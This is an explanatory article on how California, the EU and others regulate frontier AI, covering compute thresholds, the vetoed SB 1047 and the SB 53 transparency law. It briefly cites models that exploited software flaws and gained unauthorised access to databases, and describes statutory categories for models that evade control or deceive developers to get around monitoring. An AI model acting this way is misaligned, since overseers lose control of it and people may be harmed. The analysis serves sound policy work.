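# How California, Japan and other jurisdictions regulate frontier AI

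## Frontier AI, and three ways to regulate it

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law and official guidance that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. In August 2026, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, counted three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union with statutes on such models. Governments regulate these models in three broad ways. Some make developers disclose how they manage risk. Some require developers to reduce risk, with duties that can begin before a model exists. Others mainly want companies to build and use more AI, and leave safety to voluntary guidance.

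*Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that jurisdictions disagree over key definitions and scope. It noted that such details have often held up legislation.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The highest level keeps rising, so "frontier model" is a moving label that laws tie to computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

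Compute here means the amount of calculation used to train a model. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters. One arithmetic operation on a number, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

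A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a law applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". California, New York and Illinois use 10^26.

Legislators care about what a model can do, and the number of operations used to train it measures that only indirectly. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these relationships is exact and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

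They defend it anyway, mostly on practical grounds. The figure is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. It is also hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but cutting the compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Compute is also expensive. They estimated in 2024 that chip time for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, which keeps universities and most start-ups outside the law's scope.

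### Working out the number

For many language models a developer can estimate training compute from two quantities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation, which in common notation reads

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The six is a count of operations per parameter per token: about two to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

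C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nine times the EU threshold and 10% short of California's. The model would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B also falls between the two thresholds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, estimated from the model's parameters and data, in the same way, that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

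A second method is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chips peak at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the model above would take about 50 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for twelve weeks.

Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, so the true figure for this model could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls within it. Outsiders' estimates are less certain because many developers publish neither the size of the model nor the amount of data. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it checked that method against models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list from mid-2025 has 33 models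 above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not confidently place below. Regulators therefore depend heavily on developers' own calculations.

A compute threshold must also specify which compute counts. California's figure includes the main training run (pre-training) and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. The Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. If the developer makes 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training because, they say, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. Their estimate is outdated because it dates from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

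### Where the proxy fails

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the low end is a problem for a fixed threshold. At a factor of 3, a developer could match the 9 × 10^25 model after two years with 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold. At a factor of 60, it would take less than seven months.

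The compute used to run a finished model is a separate problem. A developer can have the model reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model below the 10^25 threshold can show frontier-level capability this way without adding to its training total. Developers can also copy capability from a larger model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to stay under a threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total need not include the compute that went into the larger one.

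The industry has already moved in this direction. Earlier models in OpenAI's GPT series each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 broke this pattern in 2025; following it would have taken about 10^27 operations of pre-training. Models below the threshold can also be risky in more ordinary ways. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's 2025 models fell below California's threshold, yet US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

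These points favor lower thresholds, but a fixed threshold also catches more models each year because developers keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first known model above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. If most of those later models are unremarkable for their day, the law will burden many developers who pose no special danger, which is a reason for raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. The EU lets the Commission adjust its threshold without a new statute, whereas California has asked a state department to report every year, from 2027, on whether the legislature should change the definition.

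One alternative is to consider the company's finances. California reserves most of its duties for developers that both cross 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations together with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with nothing on sale, which a revenue test alone would miss. However, a company's finances show whether it can afford to comply and very little about what its model can do.

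Measured capability is a much more direct guide to risk than training compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to have a federal body write a definition based on capability, and notes that the current thresholds have no strong technical basis. A capability test can govern release, but a duty that begins before training needs a number the developer knows in advance, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use tests of the model to decide which precautions the developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats the two measures as complements. This seems the best use of a poor proxy, although the filter still misses small, dangerous models. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models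 below its compute threshold, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it is not among the most advanced.

### Three approaches

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report what it does about risk, without setting how safe the model must be. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, is the standard example. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply with a modest plan, as long as it published and followed it.

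A safety duty requires the developer to take protective measures, or to keep risk within some standard, regardless of what it discloses. If the developer must meet this duty before a training run begins, it is a pre-training safety duty. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a safety duty. Its central test, in the text before the California Legislature, was whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the state should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

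A promotion law is instead meant to increase AI research, development and use. Japan's 2025 act, the best-known example, carries no penalties.

These are types of provision, and one statute can contain several. SB 53, a disclosure law, also promotes AI by setting up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing (California Assembly, 2025). The EU's AI Act includes promoting innovation among its aims, and it also requires developers to produce documents and reduce risks.

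### Where each approach acts in a model's life

Five stages in a model's life matter to the law. In planning, the developer decides the model's size and data and reserves the chips. It then trains the model. Next comes internal use, when staff test the model and use it for the company's work, sometimes for months. The developer may then release it to customers or the public. The fifth stage, incidents, can occur at any point once the model can act. The table shows what governments typically ask of developers or offer them under each type of rule, though no single law contains all of it.

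| Stage | Disclosure rule | Safety duty | Promotion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Publish a plan for managing severe risks | Have safeguards ready before the run starts | Fund research, data and skills |
| Training | Tell the regulator that a large run is under way | Protect the model from theft and test it as it develops | Provide public computing power |
| Internal use | Report on the risks of using the model in-house | Limit and monitor what the model can reach | Support testing and research |
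| Release | Publish test results and known risks | Hold the model back if it fails the standard | Encourage firms and public bodies to adopt it |
| Incidents | Report the event to the state | Contain the harm, then repair or withdraw the model | Study the event and issue advice |

The legal stages of a model's development do not always match the technical ones. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and the developer's later changes as part of the same model, so risk duties continue through all of them. It expects developers to estimate their compute before that run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. This disclosure duty can arise during planning, well before there is a model to test.

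A statute's wording can also fail to cover a real event. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, called the omission a mistake.

### Binding rules, guidance and liability

Hard law consists of binding rules with legal consequences, such as a fine for failing to report an incident. Guidance that relies on voluntary compliance, such as a ministry's list of good practices, is called soft law. In practice, the two depend on each other. The European Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the reading of the AI Act they set out, so a developer who ignores them takes a risk. Codes of practice work in a similar way. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers can show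 compliance by following an approved code or by other adequate means.

All three approaches act at least partly before harm occurs, whereas liability applies afterwards. If a model injures someone, a court may order the developer to pay, which gives developers a reason to take care. The state doesn't have to decide in advance which precautions work. But the victim must prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. Heim and Koessler add that tort and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. A developer whose models fall below a threshold of 10^25 operations may have no frontier duties but still face a lawsuit.

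### Acting early or acting late

How much of this a government should adopt depends on how large the risks are, but the evidence on that is thin and changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. Acting too soon may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Both dangers are real. The 10^26 threshold first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Three states have since written the same figure into law despite doubts about its basis. Meanwhile, some risks that were hypothetical a few years ago have materialised. Singer and colleagues cite models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

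They present disclosure as a way to ease the dilemma, because it produces evidence for later rules. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, requires them to report on them, and develops the means to check those reports. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53. The approach makes sense if warning signs come well before the worst harms. If they do not, or if companies fail to look for them, the reports will arrive too late to help. A pure disclosure rule also doesn't give the state the power Amodei was asking for, which is to stop a release when the reports show serious problems.

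## California's vetoed bill of 2024: safety duties before training

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions before they began training. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. In the final votes in late August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so none of its duties took effect.

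### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations suggests that the cost test was the stricter one. At that price, a developer would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the number of operations needed to reach it would have risen as computing got cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation, but the $100 million threshold was set in the bill and would have changed only with inflation.

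Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and so came under the bill. Lesser changes produced a "derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to derivatives as well as to the model itself. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for less was, read literally, neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, since a small amount of fine-tuning can strip a model of its safeguards.

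The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model did not cause or materially enable.

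### From planning to release

Under the bill, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification before training began. The protection would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. This duty did not cover copies held by others. In a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure.

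Most of the paperwork the bill would have required concerned a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. It also had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when the developer would order a full shutdown. An outsider had to be able to check whether the developer had followed the protocol. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

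Under the bill, a developer could have started training without official approval once it had done the required safety work. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, stressed that developers would need no licence to train or release a model. The state would have learned only later whether the safety work was good enough.

Further duties applied once there was a model to test. The developer had to meet them before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could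 not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes, even in-house. A company that wanted a new model only to write code for its own engineers would therefore have had to assess it first.

The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how it compared on both with developers of similarly powerful models. The standard could therefore have risen as the industry's practice improved, but it would have stayed low if developers were all careless.

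### Audits, reports and penalties

The bill would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (its parameters), a critical failure of controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

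The bill also imposed duties on companies that rented out computing power from clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines it was using. The Attorney General could request these records and could therefore learn about a large training run from someone other than the developer.

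The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance drafted by the state's Government Operations Agency. The board would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

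The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. These are small compared with a harm of $500 million, although the Attorney General could also have sued for damages. The fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If none of these occurred, a developer that breached the duties before training by having no safety protocol would have faced a court order at most.

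### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, for which federal agencies have the expertise, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had already answered the argument for federal regulation in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to the US Representative Zoe Lofgren. He wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from a ban on TikTok.

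Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google told lawmakers that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated an opposition letter that more than 130 founders signed.

In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators adopted many of its proposals, and in August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this. CalMatters (2024) listed the company as a supporter, which slightly overstated its position. Elon Musk backed the bill, as did former OpenAI employees, who gave their reasons in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

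Leading researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current models, endorsed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who once led AI research at Google Cloud, opposed it. *A victory for innovation and open source*, an article welcoming the veto, credited Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, with helping to defeat the bill.

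### Why act before training?

The risk of theft is the clearest reason to impose safety duties before training. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The developer cannot get the copy back. The files exist in some form throughout training, and an unfinished model may already be very capable, so a developer that tightens security only at release will have left the model exposed for months.

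A model can also be dangerous before release, when its developer uses it internally. A model that writes and runs code inside the company has access to some of the company's systems, and may have more freedom there than any customer would give it. A law that applies only on release does not cover this use. If the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, the developer needs a way to stop it that has already been tested, because one is hard to improvise during an emergency.

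In 2024 this last concern rested mainly on warnings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opened with one from current and former employees of AI companies, who listed loss of control over autonomous systems among the risks. The evidence is stronger now, because the break-ins that Singer and colleagues cite show that a model can do damage beyond what its operators intended. None of the break-ins came near the scale of a critical harm.

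Supporters also doubted that companies would keep voluntary promises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told LAist that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. His example supports binding rules and the bill's whistleblower protections, but it does less to support duties before training because it concerns deployment.

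### The objections and the amendments

The early drafts had a serious problem because they imposed safety duties on developers who did not yet have a model to test. The March 2024 version required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" before training, according to the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2024). In June, a coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that a provision called the "limited duty exemption" would require developers to guarantee against misuse before they had a model. A hearing transcript from CalMatters shows that Wiener later agreed to remove the provision.

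He amended the bill further in August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would record their specific tests before deployment, once they had a model to test. Because models can behave unexpectedly, the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety became a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges from compliance statements and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

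These changes answered most of the objection. Before training, the developer still had mainly to secure its systems, make a shutdown possible and plan its tests, none of which requires an exact forecast of the model's capabilities. Some guesswork remained, because the right level of security depends on how dangerous the model turns out to be.

In June, Meta made a related complaint, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the tests the bill required. When Lofgren made a similar point, Wiener replied that a draft federal standard already existed, and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. Anthropic accepted that the methods were still a research problem, but considered this a reason to make companies invest in them. It still worried that audits and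 court orders could let the state impose rigid requirements before any harm occurred.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, objected to any regulation of AI development. It argued that American technology companies had succeeded because they could research and build freely until they offered a product to the public, and that existing law already punished people who made weapons or attacked computer systems. The first point describes ordinary software well, but a stolen model can do harm without becoming a product, and prosecuting the thief does not make the developer guard the model properly.

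Andreessen Horowitz also feared that developers would leave the state. Wiener answered that leaving would not exempt them, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. The firm pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and the final version did not include one either.

Open-weight models were a harder problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot supervise how it is used. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wrote that the law should allocate responsibility in a "tailored and proportionate" way. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the concern that liability would discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights, which would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models.

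Wiener made several concessions in amendments to the bill. The shutdown duty would apply only to models the developer controlled. People who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as developers, and the original developer would be liable only for harm that its model had materially enabled. In late August, a coalition letter from CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said the amendments still did not address the core concerns about liability.

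The coalition had a point. Unlike a company that runs its model on its own computers, an open-weight developer cannot monitor users or cut them off, and users can remove any refusals trained into the model. The developer would therefore have had to show that the risk was acceptable even after such changes. This could have amounted to a ban on openly releasing dangerous models. Only an exemption for open models could have removed this burden, and the case for one is weak because developers cannot recall published weights.

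### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, said that safety protocols "must be adopted", and acknowledged that a California-only approach might be justified. But he objected to how the bill selected models and to the evidence behind it.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In July, Wiener had defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a way to exclude models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm, and had noted that regulators could revise it. But that power would not have resolved Newsom's objection, because the agency could lower the number of operations but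 could not change the $100 million cost test. A dangerous model that cost less would still have been outside the law.

Newsom was therefore right about the gap, but it is a poor reason for a veto. The gap is a reason to add small models to the law, whereas the veto left large models without these duties too. A broader bill would also have covered the start-ups that many opponents wanted to protect. Newsom gave no evidence that the bill would have given the public a false sense of security.

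He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But context matters much less for the harms in SB 1047 than for harms such as a biased hiring decision. A general chatbot that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if most of its users want help with their email, and a thief can use a stolen model in any setting. The bill also regulated each model as a whole rather than its individual functions, although a harmless large model would still have needed a protocol and annual audits.

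Newsom's demand for evidence was more persuasive. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had likewise told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained after the August amendments. Wiener himself said that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so the case for the bill depended on extrapolation. Based on its work with biosecurity and cybersecurity experts, Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years. This was an informed judgement by a company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

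This demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The bill's test records, audits and incident reports would have supplied some of the missing evidence. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

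Newsom did not object to the timing of the duties. His veto message does not discuss theft, internal use or the ability to shut a model down, so the veto gives little guidance on whether a state should regulate before training. Newsom convened a working group on frontier models the same month, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and its report contributed to the disclosure law of 2025.

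## California's 2025 law: publish, report and protect whistleblowers

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their own rules for managing severe risks and to follow them. They must also report certain incidents to the state, and they may not punish safety staff who report safety concerns. These requirements replace the earlier bill's central duty, which was to take reasonable care that a model did not cause critical harm.

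### The report behind the law

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill, but much of SB 53 follows the report's principles.

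The group started from how little people outside the companies knew. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for their measures against those risks and 15% for the models' effects once in use. These scores measure openness, not safety, so a company with weak precautions could score well by describing them in full.

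The group therefore wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. It thought this information should often go to the public as well as to regulators, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources to look for it. It also warned that disclosure alone is often not enough, and recommended outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

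It also drew on the history of older technologies. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, after nearly a decade of fact-finding and industry opposition. The rule saved lives without making cars less useful or unaffordable. The comparison is limited because a seat belt is a single device that demonstrably works, and frontier models had no agreed equivalent in 2025. That is a reason to collect information first, roughly as SB 53 does.

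An earlier version of SB 53 protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025, three weeks after the report came out. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office said the rules would "codify" commitments on safety testing and written protocols that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily.

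### Which developers and which risks

The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

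Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI. A laboratory owned by a big corporation is therefore a large developer from its first frontier model, even if the laboratory sells nothing. An independent laboratory whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 does not become a large developer until 2027, even if it releases a very capable model before then.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a short report with each release, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that never filed a report could not be fined under the act.

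The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
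- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second of these excludes cyberattacks that humans oversee. If a criminal gang directed a model at every step of an attack, the attack would fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The bill was broader in July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. It then covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The final text covers only single incidents, so a hundred separate thefts of $20 million each would not count as a catastrophe.

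### How a promise becomes enforceable

The law's core requirement is a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. Each large developer must write one, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models its staff use internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of these subjects.

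Before 2026, a developer that broke a safety promise risked little more than bad publicity. Suppose a company promised that an outside group would test any model with strong hacking abilities before release, then skipped the test to meet a deadline. Under SB 53, the promise is in the company's public framework, so anyone can hold the company to it. Skipping the test is a violation because the company must comply with that framework. The company must also summarise the role of outside evaluators when it releases the model, so it could hide the missing test only by making a false statement, which would be another violation. The state's Attorney General could sue over both.

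Holding developers to their own frameworks works only as well as what those frameworks promise. A developer that never promised an outside test does not have to arrange one, and a developer that did can drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The law doesn't require the justification to be good. It also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones. Publication partly offsets this, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see when a developer weakens its framework.

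The ban on false statements covers a developer's claims about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers claims about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Failing to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company that honestly misread its own rules could still be in breach of them.

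### Release reports and internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

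Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers don't need a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments.

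The difference matters because a developer's most capable model may be one it has not released. The working group had pointed out that laboratories handling dangerous organisms must follow rules on internal research even if they never release anything. Under SB 53, the state learns about internal risks mainly from the developer's own summaries, and the public may learn nothing.

### Reporting incidents

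Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

The statute covers four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

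Three of these four require harm to have already occurred, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to give early warning. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report until the theft injured someone or led to a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

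Incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can examine only the frameworks and release reports. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports, with the details anonymised and combined. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies reported in 2026.

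### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company is ignoring its framework. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper.

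Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also tell directors and officers about the reports at least once a quarter, except that a director or officer accused in a report is not told about it.

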